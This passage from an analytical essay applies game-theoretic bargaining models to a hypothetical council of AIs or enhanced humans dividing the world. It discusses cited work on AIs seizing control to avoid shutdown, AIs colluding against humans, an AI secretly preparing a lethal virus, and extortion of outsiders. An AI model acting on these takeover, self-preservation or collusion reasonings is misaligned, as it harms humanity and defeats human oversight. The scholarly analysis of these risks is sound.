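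A commitment problem can also arise without growth if striking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares the sides to two gunslingers with no sheriff, who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In the steel example, suppose the first attacker wins 65 percent of the time. Ana and Bo then each need at least 45 units to leave the other alone, so the range of divisions both would accept shrinks from 40 units wide to 10. If the first attacker wins more than 70 percent of the time, no division keeps both from attacking. Expecting to deal with each other again helped in the Warwick experiments, but it doesn't help here, because the victim may not survive to retaliate.

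Some of the things rivals bargain over make whoever holds them stronger. Each valley that Ana lets Bo settle gives him more workers and a better position to demand the next. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. But Powell discusses a result of Fearon's showing that if each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the sides can keep adjusting the terms without fighting. War becomes likely when a single concession changes those odds sharply, as a mountain pass might. A large data centre might change them that much for Factor.

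*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war depends partly on chance. For a council that has to last, even small risks add up. If each crisis had a 1 percent chance of ending in war, a council that went through a hundred of them would have a 63 percent chance of at least one war.

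### How fast the balance can shift

The effect of speed is easier to see over a longer period. Suppose that Ana and Bo plan forty years ahead and that war destroys a fifth of all later output, since Powell often treats the cost of war as a fraction of what is at stake. War now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 4,000 = 1,600 units to Bo. If Ana's chance of winning jumps from 50 to 90 percent next year, she can secure 0.9 × 0.8 × 3,900 = 2,808 by fighting then. That leaves Bo at most 1,192, less than he expects from war now, so he attacks now. If the same rise takes twenty years, at two points a year, Ana can never secure more than about 1,690 by fighting, which leaves Bo up to 2,310, so they can keep the peace.

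Slow change does less to keep the peace between people who plan very far ahead. If Ana and Bo planned more than 120 years ahead, a twenty-year rise would be short by comparison, and Bo would again do better to attack at once. Enhanced people who expected to live for centuries, or AIs that expected to run indefinitely, might therefore be harder to keep at peace than people who expected to retire.

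An enhanced child takes about twenty years to grow up, so Ana and Bo would have plenty of warning before a new generation changed the balance between them. AI improves much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a person. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and showed some capabilities still improving exponentially.

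The pace may also be rising. METR reported earlier that month that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times, and says METR attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If so, the shift in power would be self-reinforcing. But METR calls the estimates very uncertain, and Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

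These figures are also limited because they come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. Estimates become less precise near the top of a test's range. Ajeya Cotra, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), reports that one Claude model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI is far shorter, and that it grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. No one has shown how the length of the coding tasks an AI can complete relates to its chance of winning a war.

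Progress endangers a council only if it changes the members' relative strength. If Lattice, Factor and Pulse all double their abilities every four months, they stay equal. But the faster progress is, the larger the gap in ability that a given lead in time produces. With abilities doubling every four months, an AI four months ahead would be twice as capable as its rivals. If they doubled every two years, the same lead would make it only about 12 percent more capable.

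### What equality does for the council

Anyone who finds peace among Ana, Bo and Chen plausible is probably assuming that the three start out equal and that none of them could double in strength over a summer. The peace may therefore depend largely on rough equality and slow change, which have little to do with kindness or good sense. Equality is stipulated for the AI council too. Change is slow among humans because people take years to grow up, but enhancement by implants could remove that limit for humans too.

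Equality matters because it makes an attack likely to lose more than it gains. Denis Saklakov, in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), models an AI that earns a reward r in every period until humans shut it down. It can accept the risk of shutdown or take a one-time loss to seize control. If the chance of shutdown is 1 percent per period and the AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the previous one's, cooperation is worth about 50r to it and seizing control is worth 99r minus the loss. It should therefore seize control unless the loss is more than about 49r. Saklakov proves that if the AI loses nothing by confronting humans, no stable peace exists, because humans who foresee the threat will try to shut it down first.

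Saklakov assumes, however, that a takeover always succeeds. If a takeover had only an even chance of success and failure meant shutdown, it would be worth at most 49.5r to the AI, slightly less than cooperation, even if the attempt brought no other losses. Uncertainty about who would win therefore removes the AI's incentive to seize control in his example. The humans in his model also can't offer the AI anything, such as a lower chance of shutdown, so he says little about what bargaining could achieve.

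Three equal members can still become unequal by forming alliances. If the chance of victory matches the share of power, Ana and Bo together have a two-thirds chance of taking everything from Chen. On average this gives them the two thirds they already have, minus their losses from the war, so they have no reason to attack. But if two against one wins 95 percent of the time, they gain by attacking unless their losses exceed about 28 percent of everything at stake. Chen would have to concede something to them to prevent an attack. Ana and Bo would also have to consider how they would divide the world afterwards, with no third member to restrain either of them.

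Staying equal also costs money. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring a rival forever costs more than trying to eliminate it. He quotes President Eisenhower, who worried in 1953 that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union would drive the United States to war or some form of dictatorship. If Ana and Bo's odds stay even for four years, each gets 200 units from peace and 180 from war. But if each must spend 10 units a year on arms to stay equal, and the winner of a war would need none, peace is worth only 160, so both would rather fight. A treaty that held spending to 4 units a year would make peace worth 184, provided that each could check the other's spending.

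### The case for and against peace with AIs

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this literature to a conflict between humans and AIs of roughly equal power. He thinks there is a significant chance of war even if both sides act rationally. They would struggle to agree on who would win, because an AI's test scores don't convert into a chance of victory and no such war has happened before. AIs may also analyse evidence differently from humans. The AIs' power could also grow suddenly, either because larger models acquire new abilities without warning or because AIs speed up AI research.

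Goldstein also worries about how a war would stay limited. People often stop escalation at obvious lines, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons, that each side expects the other to notice and respect. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Limited war is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. AIs may have no cities or civilians for an enemy to spare, so the familiar lines would be of little use to them, and neither side could be that confident that the other would hold back.

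Some of these problems are milder within an AI council. If Lattice and Factor have similar designs, each may be able to judge the other's abilities and reasoning better than a human could. Rapid growth in their capabilities remains a problem. Goldstein proposes to cap increases in AI capabilities, measure them more carefully, make AIs more like humans, and perhaps give them territory and a part in democratic institutions. Much of this would recreate conditions that a human council already has.

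Some people in forum debates about AI draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same model. They argue that differing values do not by themselves predict war. Economists routinely model strangers, firms and countries as having no aims in common, but don't usually predict that they will fight. Proponents of this argument find that most people expect genetically enhanced humans to trade and compromise with everyone else, even if the enhanced humans became a separate species. They see no reason to expect less of AIs, because war would harm AIs too.

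The bargaining argument is right about the model. A and B could want anything, so someone who predicts war has to identify what would stop them from making a deal. But the argument gives reason to expect peace only if nothing stops them, and Goldstein gives reasons to think something might. Critics add that economists still disagree about what causes wars among humans, and that there would probably be more wars if people had no empathy. Others reply that people in 1500 presumably had empathy too, and they fought more than we do. Wealth and trade may explain the difference, since both give people more to lose, but nobody in the exchange claims to know.

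### Aims that defeat bargaining

Fearon also assumes that neither side likes gambling, meaning that each values half of the prize for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. AIs with unlimited appetites can meet this assumption. If Lattice values each extra tonne of crystal as much as the last, half the world's matter is worth as much to it as an even chance of all of it. The losses from war then make the sure half better. Factor may be even more cautious, because larger numbers take more computing power to factor, so doubling its resources would less than double the length of its table.

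Bargaining gets harder if doubling an agent's share more than doubles its value to that agent. Suppose Ana and Bo each value a share at its square, so that half is worth 0.25 and everything is worth 1. If each has an even chance of winning everything, and war takes 0.2 off each one's score, fighting is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to each. Each therefore needs about 55 percent of the total to stay at peace, which they can't both have. Fearon compares a leader with such preferences to a compulsive gambler, who keeps betting until he loses his state. He doubts that many leaders have been like this, with Hitler as a possible exception. Such preferences might be more common on a council, because people who win a third of the world may well include some who gambled for it and were lucky.

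The extreme case is an agent that values only total control. If Pulse wants the whole sky silent except for its own signal, 99 percent of the sky is worth nothing to it. It would fight a war with one chance in a hundred of winning, as long as it would lose little it cared about by fighting. Chen would be just as hard to satisfy if he counted anything short of worldwide worship as failure. So this danger depends on a member's aims, not on whether the member is human.

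Powell's coin toss also applies to two agents who each want everything. Both would rather toss a coin for the world than fight over it at even odds. But the loser would have nothing left that it valued, so it would have little reason not to fight. Knowing more about such an opponent can make war more likely. Powell points out that in 1939 the British government became more willing to fight Hitler as it became more certain of what he wanted.

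### Peace on the stronger side's terms

A settlement that both sides prefer to war can still be terrible for one of them. If Ana has a 99 percent chance of winning and would lose 1 of the 100 units at stake by fighting, she will accept no less than 98, which leaves Bo at most 2. Partly for this reason, Goldstein restricts his analysis to AIs of roughly human power. The stronger side loses less in a conflict as the gap in power widens, and he thinks the model does not apply to people who step on anthills.

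Critics of the hopeful forum argument make the same point about humanity. By bargaining with a far stronger AI, people could get at most what the AI would have to give up to get rid of them. Suppose a peace treaty on those terms left humanity with 2 percent of the Earth's land. Eight billion people would need about 4 percent even if they lived as densely as people do in Bangladesh.

The weaker side can improve its terms by threatening to destroy what the stronger side wants. If Bo could ruin another 30 units' worth of Ana's property in a war, she would accept as little as 68, leaving up to 32 for him. But he has to convince her that he would do it, and any accident or misunderstanding would do more damage.

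A fair settlement may not stay fair. If Ana's strength grows slowly enough, Bo never has a good moment to attack, and she can ask for a little more each year as her odds of winning improve. He could go from half the world to almost none without either of them breaking the peace. Unlike the people outside the council, he would at least have had something to bargain with along the way.

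## Protection for people outside the council

Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, once asked on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a hopeful picture of the future, in which many people have powerful AI and a balance of power between the systems keeps the law in force. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that superintelligent AIs would form a natural coalition that excludes mammals, so there would be a balance of power among the AIs but humans would not be part of it. The AIs could reach agreements by reasoning about each other, or jointly build new systems they all trusted.

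D'Angelo answered that one could say something similar about lawyers. Prosecutors and defence lawyers speak the same jargon and deal with each other more often than with the citizens they represent. They could collude against everyone else, yet the legal system mostly works. Yudkowsky replied that all the lawyers together cannot casually exterminate everyone who isn't a lawyer. D'Angelo thought they would not want to even if they could, because they would be worse off without the rest of humanity and it would go against their values. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that building even one AI with such values is the unsolved problem, and that without one, a coalition of AIs would gain nothing by protecting us.

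The exchange contains two explanations for the lawyers' restraint, that they cannot win and that they do not want to. A commenter notes that if "lawyer" includes everyone who enforces the law, including soldiers and police, the lawyers could kill everyone else. They don't, so weakness can't be the whole explanation. A soldier has other reasons for restraint, since he eats food that civilians grow and most of his relatives are civilians. An AI that ran its own power plants and had no relatives would have neither reason.

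### Dividing the world without its people

Suppose Lattice, Factor and Pulse are dividing all of Earth's land, energy and materials, which total 100 units. Each AI can insist on a share because it can fight. The eight billion people outside the council cannot fight, and suppose for now that the AIs need nothing from them. The three AIs could leave people 4 units and divide the other 96, but none of them wants to. They can agree on any division within their bargaining range that gives people nothing, and no member will have a reason to reopen it on people's behalf.

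*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) states the general rule that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. This can be less than it had before the two sides met. A fishing village that has lived off its bay for centuries can lose the bay in a treaty that all three council members consider fair.

D'Angelo doubted that AIs would bother to harm people. He said he might kill an ant that gets into his house, but he doesn't waste time killing all the ants outside. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why an AI might kill people anyway. They could build a rival AI, the AI might boil the oceans to cool a huge burst of computation, and it could use their atoms. D'Angelo replied that an AI with that much power could easily stop people from building rivals and preserve them while it carried out its projects, and that energy would probably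 run short before atoms did. These are good replies if the AI has modest needs. But Lattice never has enough, and sparing people would still leave it with less, so it might destroy them to get more even if it had no interest in harming them.

### One member who cares

A single member who wants the outsiders to live may be enough to protect them. Suppose that Chen, on the human council, follows a tradition that requires him to shelter strangers. Ana wants the outsiders' land for wilderness. Bo wants happy people but has no attachment to the ones now alive, and he would rather use the land for new people who could be happy on less. Chen offers each of them a third of the 100 units, as before, and takes the outsiders' 4 units out of his own third, which leaves him about 29. Ana and Bo lose nothing by accepting. Chen gains if he values the outsiders having those 4 units more than having them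 himself.

A member who cares about the outsiders must give up more to protect them if another member wants them gone for a separate reason. Factor, for example, might fear that humans would build a rival AI. If getting rid of the humans is worth 5 units to Factor, a caring colleague would have to give up 9 units in all: 4 for the humans to live on and 5 to Factor for tolerating them.

Yudkowsky thinks protecting outsiders could take far fewer resources. An AI that placed any noticeable value on people living happily could copy their minds while killing their bodies, and run the copies on a computer the size of a basketball. The copies would experience a million good years in a few days, and then the AI would reuse the computer. Many people would not call this protection, so it matters what the council member who cares about outsiders wants for them. Yudkowsky argued that needing so few resources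 doesn't help, because nobody knows how to build an AI whose goal this arrangement would satisfy best.

The chance that a council has a caring member depends on how similar its members are. This illustration assumes that each of three members has a 50 percent chance of caring. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one member cares is 87.5 percent (1 − 0.5^3). If all three come from one training process, and therefore all care or all don't, it is 50 percent. If two share a process and the third comes from elsewhere, it is 75 percent. Ana, Bo and Chen probably differ more than three copies of one AI would, though a shared upbringing would bring them closer to the 50 percent case. Whether AIs would care about people at all is a separate question.

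This calculation assumes that one caring member is enough, which may be wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single superintelligent agent could choose an attack that is hard to defend against, such as releasing a lethal and highly contagious virus it had prepared in secret. Even with help from friendly AIs, people would need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine. A caring member can offer an indifferent one something in return for holding back, but this fails with a member that refuses to bargain. If every member that doesn't care refuses to bargain, all three have to care. The chance of that is 12.5 percent for independent members and 50 percent for members from a single training process, so variety becomes a disadvantage.

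A member that cares about outsiders may also lose influence by giving to them. Chen's 4 units are 12 percent of his share. Suppose that every decade Chen gives away 12 percent of his holdings, and then what each member has left doubles. After a century he would have about an eighth of the council's power instead of a third. Mohseni proves a related result for AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and concludes that one well-aligned AI is not enough to keep humans better off than they were before AI. If several members care about outsiders, each benefits from what the others give and would prefer that the others do the giving.

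The amount of concern needed to protect outsiders may also rise as an AI's methods improve. Suppose Lattice could make 4 million tonnes of crystal from the outsiders' 4 units today, and 400 million tonnes after improving its methods. Lattice would value the outsiders no more than before, but sparing them would mean giving up a hundred times as much crystal. Mohseni describes an AI that needs nothing from people and gives a weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own output. It can make κ units of output from all the world's resources, and people need a share x of those resources to reach the welfare b that they had before AI. The AI will leave them that share only if α is at least κx / (κx + b). Mohseni sets b at about 0.63. If people need a tenth of all resources, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least 61 percent when κ is 10, and over 99 percent when κ is 1,000.

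The exact percentages depend on the units used to measure welfare and output, so only the trend matters. The trend also depends on the AI having an appetite like Lattice's, so that it gets more value from the same resources as it becomes more capable. If better technology reduced the share that people need as fast as it raised the AI's output, the required weight would stay the same. Mohseni grants this but doubts that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy without limit. An appetite as modest as Chen's would help more, because a member who has nearly everything he wants can give away 4 units without missing them.

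### Outsiders as hostages

A member's concern for outsiders gives the other members something to threaten. Ana wants the farmland for her forests, so when Chen gives her something in exchange for leaving it alone, he is compensating her for a loss. But suppose she threatens to burn the outsiders' granaries, which would not help any forest. Saving the granaries is worth 20 units to Chen, and burning them would leave Ana 1 unit worse off. She demands 15 units to spare them. If Chen believes her, he is 5 units better off agreeing than refusing.

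If Chen didn't care about the outsiders, Ana would have no reason to make the threat, because nobody on the council would pay her to withdraw it. The outsiders would be in danger only when they got in someone's way. Because he does care, they may be safer from neglect but more exposed to extortion, and the more he cares, the more Ana can demand. Paying her doesn't end the problem, because she can threaten the granaries again next year.

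Chen could try to become known as someone who never gives in to threats. If Ana were sure of this, she would expect to lose 1 unit and gain nothing by burning the granaries, so she would have no reason to threaten them. But she may want to test him by burning them, and then the outsiders would starve. A treaty in which Bo joins Chen in punishing any threat against outsiders might work better. Bo might agree because he has people of his own whom Ana could threaten next.

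The same thing could happen on a council of AIs. If one member cared about people, Pulse could threaten those people. One way to tell extortion from compensation is to ask what the threatening member would do if nobody cared about the outsiders. In the example, Ana would still take the farmland, but she would leave the granaries alone.

### Ties between enhanced and ordinary people

Practical ties, as well as caring, might protect ordinary people from enhanced ones. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, kh's reply to Millidge, lists several of these ties.

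One protection for people outside the council is that all humans need much the same air, food and climate. An enhanced person who made the planet unlivable for everyone else would have to live there too. A small group could seal itself inside a dome, but a dome is expensive and hard to leave. AIs would mostly not share these needs. A program can run on any suitable computer, including one in air that would suffocate a person, and kh finds it easy to imagine AIs that don't mind a very different environment or even prefer one. As long as AIs rely on the power grid and on factories that people run, a disaster that destroyed these would hurt both AIs and people. But this gives AIs a reason to protect the grid and the factories, and to protect people only while people keep them running.

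Families would also tie enhanced people to outsiders. Enhanced children would grow up in many different families, schools and countries, and most would have parents, cousins and friends of ordinary ability. kh imagines a network of caring in which a few steps connect almost any two people. Chen may care nothing for a stranger in Peru, but he cares about his sister, whose friend has a son there. AIs have no parents or cousins in this sense, although some people may grow attached to them. The network would also protect outsiders less if only three people held power, because they might have only a few hundred relatives between them, while a million enhanced people would have relatives nearly everywhere.

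Enhanced and ordinary people would also live under the same laws. kh observes that a law against tricking the parents of an enhanced child out of their property would naturally protect the Amish too. Shared laws could protect people from AIs in the same way only if someone wrote them to cover both, and if they still bound the AIs once the AIs were powerful enough to ignore them.

Finally, ordinary people would remain useful to enhanced ones. An enhanced human takes decades to raise and needs about as much food as anyone else, so there would never be enough of them to do all the work. kh therefore expects people of average intelligence to stay employable for a long time. By contrast, a new copy of a capable AI could soon be very cheap. AIs might also do their research in an internal code, in which case they could find it harder to explain a task to a human than to do it themselves.

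### What people could still supply

Economists answer the worry about cheap AI by pointing out that even a worker who is worse at everything can have a comparative advantage, meaning that they give up less than others do by taking on a particular job. Suppose an hour of Factor's machine time can produce either 20 kilograms of zinc or 100 units of factoring work, while a person can mine 1 kilogram an hour. Each kilogram the person mines frees enough machine time for 5 units of factoring, so Factor gains by hiring them at any hourly wage worth less than those 5 units.

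But comparative advantage only shows that the person's work is worth something. It may still be worth less than the land, food and energy the person uses. If Factor could do 8 units of factoring with the resources that support the miner for an hour, it would gain more by taking those resources than by buying the zinc. Something similar happened to horses. They could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles arrived, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them, and Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules.

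In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) base a proposal for peace on trade of this kind. Under present law, AI companies own their AIs and would want to shut down or reprogram any whose goals differed from the company's. An AI that expected this would try to prevent it. The two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disable the other first. A legal right not to be shut down would not solve this, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and because it would help AIs only by making people worse off.

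Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could not enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because the victims of a breach would not survive to sue. But courts could enforce small deals, such as a trade of computing power for a cancer cure. After billions of such deals, each side would expect to gain more from future trade than from destroying the other. The model assumes that AIs have their own goals, can think strategically and are at least moderately powerful, and that people still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, people could have something to sell for longer than many expect. They set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them.

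*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) starts from harsher assumptions. Its superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. If people can punish theft severely enough, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can flee to a rival AI's territory, the first AI takes only part of what they produce so that they will stay. Even when people have nowhere to go, a patient AI has a reason to leave them enough to keep working, like a ruler who expects to collect taxes for many years.

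To illustrate the last case, suppose that the AI can either seize 100 units of zinc this year and then get only 10 a year from a ruined population, or tax people 30 units every year. If it values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's, taxation is worth 300 units to it and seizure only 190. In Thompson's model, even an AI with a single chance to steal may hold back, because people can threaten to produce only what they need to live on, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor flee, and that the AI cares little about the future.

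The numbers depend on a population that the AI cannot easily replace. If Factor could seize the mines and run them with robots for 40 units a year, seizure would be worth 460 units, and taxation would not be better however patient Factor was. Thompson rules this out by assuming that the AI's income after a seizure is lower than its tax income. His case of payment in advance also assumes that the AI would rather ignore people who have almost nothing than rob them, which may be false if it wants the land they live on.

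Thompson allows that a superintelligence might enslave people, but expects that it would feed them because hungry slaves produce less. He also expects rivalry between AIs to protect people, but peace among council members could remove that protection and leave outsiders worse off. For example, Ana and Bo might compete for workers by taxing them lightly, until they sign a treaty under which each sends back people who flee from the other. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of collusion between AIs. If two AIs can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at humans' expense, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to.

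### When the AI no longer needs anyone

Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful but weak AI might strike a deal with people. But they expect an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself to keep the deal only until it can take over, because people could otherwise still switch it off. They think such an AI is better compared to an invasive species, which competes with a native species for the same place and often displaces it, than to a predator. A predator that hunts its prey to extinction loses its food, whereas companies are building AIs to do the work that people do now. These analogies illustrate how a deal could fail, but not how soon.

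Mohseni's model gives the condition for such a deal more precisely. Suppose people need 10 percent of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If an AI that doesn't care about them could produce 60 percent of its output without their help, their cooperation is worth up to 40 percent to it, so it can give them 10 percent and still gain. Once it can produce 95 percent alone, their cooperation is worth at most 5 percent. People could then get their 10 percent only if they could also destroy more than 5 percent of its output in a conflict.

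If an AI that depends on people bargains hard, it will give them only what it takes to keep them working, and still less if they compete with one another. Suppose Lattice needs electricians and can hire them in any of fifty countries. Each country's electricians will undercut the rest until none of them earns more than they would without a deal. According to Mohseni, people can avoid this only if they jointly control something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. The AI then has to satisfy whoever controls the chips, and everyone else depends on that group to treat them well.

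Mohseni assumes, but does not show, that AIs will need people less as they become more capable. If new tasks for humans kept appearing, AIs' dependence on people might never end. Thompson asks whether humanity avoids catastrophe, while Mohseni sets a higher standard by asking whether people are better off than they were before AI. A population that pays heavy taxes to Factor for a thousand years would meet Thompson's standard but not Mohseni's.

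The optimists and pessimists therefore both expect people to have some protection while a powerful AI needs what they supply, but none of them has measured how long that will last. Enhanced humans could need other people indefinitely, because people remain slow and expensive to make. AIs' need for people looks more temporary, and its length depends on how soon robots can mine zinc, build chips and repair power lines.

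### Law without shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about the values of future AIs. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he argues that our ancestors feared strangers because their ways of keeping the peace worked only among people they knew. Since then we have developed trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work between parties who want very different things. The parties only need to know what behaviour to expect from each other and how to translate each other's language.

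Hanson thinks property could protect people even if they were no longer useful. Elsewhere he compares living among vastly more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country. A pensioner has few skills to sell, so he looks for a country that respects his property, and he doesn't much mind what the locals value. Unlike the horses, which had only their labour to offer, people would have savings. They own most of the Earth's land today, and if AIs respected their titles, they could live on the rent. A small fraction of a much larger economy could support them comfortably.

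This argument depends on AIs having a reason to respect human property titles. Hanson's reason is that AIs will need law to keep the peace among themselves, and the same law could cover humans. If Factor cancelled people's claims to their land, Lattice might wonder whether its own claims were next. Hanson therefore recommends that humans and AIs live among each other and use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between them as possible.

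A group can respect property among its own members and still rob everyone else. European settlers in North America enforced land titles against one another while taking land from Native peoples, and taking that land did not undermine their own property system. AIs could easily make the same distinction, because they could tell a human owner from an AI. A commenter who disagreed with Hanson expected AIs to prefer living apart from people and to invent institutions that suited their own minds and that people would find it hard to take part in. Hanson replied that law, trade and treaties have kept the peace with powerful foreigners far better than attempts to change their values. Another commenter thought that AIs resemble children more than foreigners, since we bring them into existence and have some success in teaching our children values.

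Mohseni objects that a law needs an enforcer if it is to keep protecting people after they lose all their leverage. If the enforcer is another AI, whether the law holds depends on how much that AI cares about people. If the law is instead a constraint built into each AI, the builders have already solved much of the problem of giving AIs acceptable values. The same applies to Ana, Bo and Chen, who have no police above them. Chen can persuade the other two to sign a law that gives the fishing village its bay, but if Ana later sends ships to clear the bay, Chen will have to stop them himself or pay Bo to help.

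## Shared evolved psychology

Before Chen sends ships to the bay or pays Bo to help him, he will try to predict how Ana would respond. He can start by imagining himself in her place, because her mind works much like his. She gets angry, dreads losing what she has, and cares what the other two think of her. Chen knows this without having studied her. If such understanding helps the human council keep the peace, then Lattice, Factor and Pulse need it or a substitute.

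### Why human minds share a design

A human universal is a trait that anthropologists find in every known culture. According to *human universal*, a page on the forum LessWrong, the anthropologist Donald Brown has listed more than a hundred. People everywhere tell stories, make promises, keep secrets and get jealous. But a trait found in every culture can be missing in individuals. Every culture has some people with no sense of humour, for example, so Brown's list doesn't show that all three members of a council would share these traits.

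Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* that a complex adaptation can be inherited reliably only if nearly everyone has all the genes for it. Complex adaptations are organs or mental mechanisms whose many parts work only together, and building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes, so if one parent carried the genes for one design and the other carried the genes for a rival design, their child would inherit an unworkable mixture.

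The two sexes are only an apparent exception, because both carry almost all the genes for both the male and female designs, and a switch on the Y chromosome determines which one develops. If only women carried the genes for female organs and only men carried those for male organs, every child would inherit parts of both sets.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, illustrates the argument with numbers. If a mechanism needs six genes, and each is independently present in a tenth of the population, the chance that someone has all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The genes therefore bring almost no benefit on average and don't spread. Larger mechanisms need their genes to be very common. If a mechanism needs a hundred genes and 99 percent of people have each one, only 37 percent have the full set.

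People still differ genetically in many ways, and Tooby and Cosmides think parasites are the main reason. They compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't eat the others. Varied proteins likewise protect people from their neighbours' diseases without changing how their organs or minds work.

People's shared design may determine much or little of what they want. The philosopher David Buller summarises evolutionary psychology as holding that the mind consists of hundreds or thousands of special-purpose devices, each with its own genetic specification. If that is right, people share many detailed motives. If they mainly share a general ability to learn, they could have the same design and still want incompatible things. For example, two identical machines could be built to make as many copies as possible of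 the first object they see. If one saw a paperclip first and the other a pencil, they would go on to make different things.

### Human disagreement and the range of possible minds

Yudkowsky uses this argument to show how unusual human minds may be. *Mind design space*, another LessWrong page, points out that we can safely assume a stranger feels happiness and anger, has senses like ours and speaks a language, but we can't assume any of this about an AI. All the humans who have ever lived would occupy a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* warns against picturing AIs as a neighboring tribe with peculiar customs. Two AIs could differ more from each other than either differs from us.

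Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) applies the idea to ethics. Two people arguing about abortion may be relying on a shared standard that neither fully understands, so one of them can be wrong about what it implies. A paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser share no such standard, so they have nothing to argue about. Yudkowsky advises against treating other humans as if they were this different from us. He suggests that our standard is shared even by a psychopath who would choose, once fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about others. He allows that some psychopaths might refuse. One commenter replied that it would be far more extreme to claim that none of the 6.5 billion people then alive was a stable psychopath.

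If Yudkowsky is right, Ana and Bo might find that part of their rivalry rests on a mistake they could correct with further thought. But Carlsmith's doubts about reflection apply here too. Some of his friends have ethical views that would lead them to accept futures Yudkowsky thinks almost worthless, in which people spend eternity repeating one perfect experience or live in machines that feed them pleasant illusions.

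*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. Humans are then a negligible fraction of possible minds, but this is weak evidence about what AIs will be like, because engineers don't choose designs at random. They might choose designs that resemble us, or train AIs on human writing. If an AI does resemble a human, the cause must be something other than common descent.

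### Differences that remain

Tooby and Cosmides expect people to differ mostly in degree. Everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, for example, while some people have a "shorter fuse". A shared mechanism can also produce different behaviour in different circumstances. They suggest that people may have evolved to be aggressive when aggression is likely to get them what they want. Larger and stronger people would then be aggressive more often, even if the mechanism were identical in everyone. As possible evidence, they cite research from the 1950s in which 60 percent of juvenile delinquents had muscular builds and fewer than 5 percent had slender ones. This is weak support, since gangs may prefer muscular recruits. But if the suggestion is right, giving Ana a third of the world's power could change her behaviour without changing her nature. She might stay polite to Bo, who can hit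 back, but become overbearing toward the defenceless fishermen.

The argument also leaves room for rare personality types, if rarity is an advantage. In a standard model, "hawks" fight over food and "doves" back down. Suppose the food adds 10 points to an animal's fitness and losing a fight subtracts 100. Two hawks each expect (10 − 100) / 2 = −45, a hawk takes all 10 from a dove, and two doves get 5 each on average. If one animal in ten is a hawk, both types average 4.5, so neither replaces the other. Sociopathy might persist similarly, because a few exploiters can prosper among trusting people. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no human personality trait that met their standards for such a strategy. They would expect a complex strategy to depend on a simple genetic switch or on cues from the environment, so anyone could carry most of the genes for it. A single mutation can also disable a mechanism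 that everyone else has. Shared human psychology therefore can't guarantee that a particular council member has a working conscience.

Enhancement could also make human minds less alike. Mutation almost never changes many parts at once in a way that keeps them working together, as engineers do when they redesign a car. Yudkowsky, replying to a commenter, agreed that the limits he described don't apply to things people make. Choosing embryos with common genetic variants adjusts existing parts, so it should leave most of the shared design in place, although extreme combinations could still disrupt it. An implant, however, could give Ana machinery that Bo and Chen lack, and the argument for their similarity would not cover that part of her mind.

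### How similarity helps negotiators

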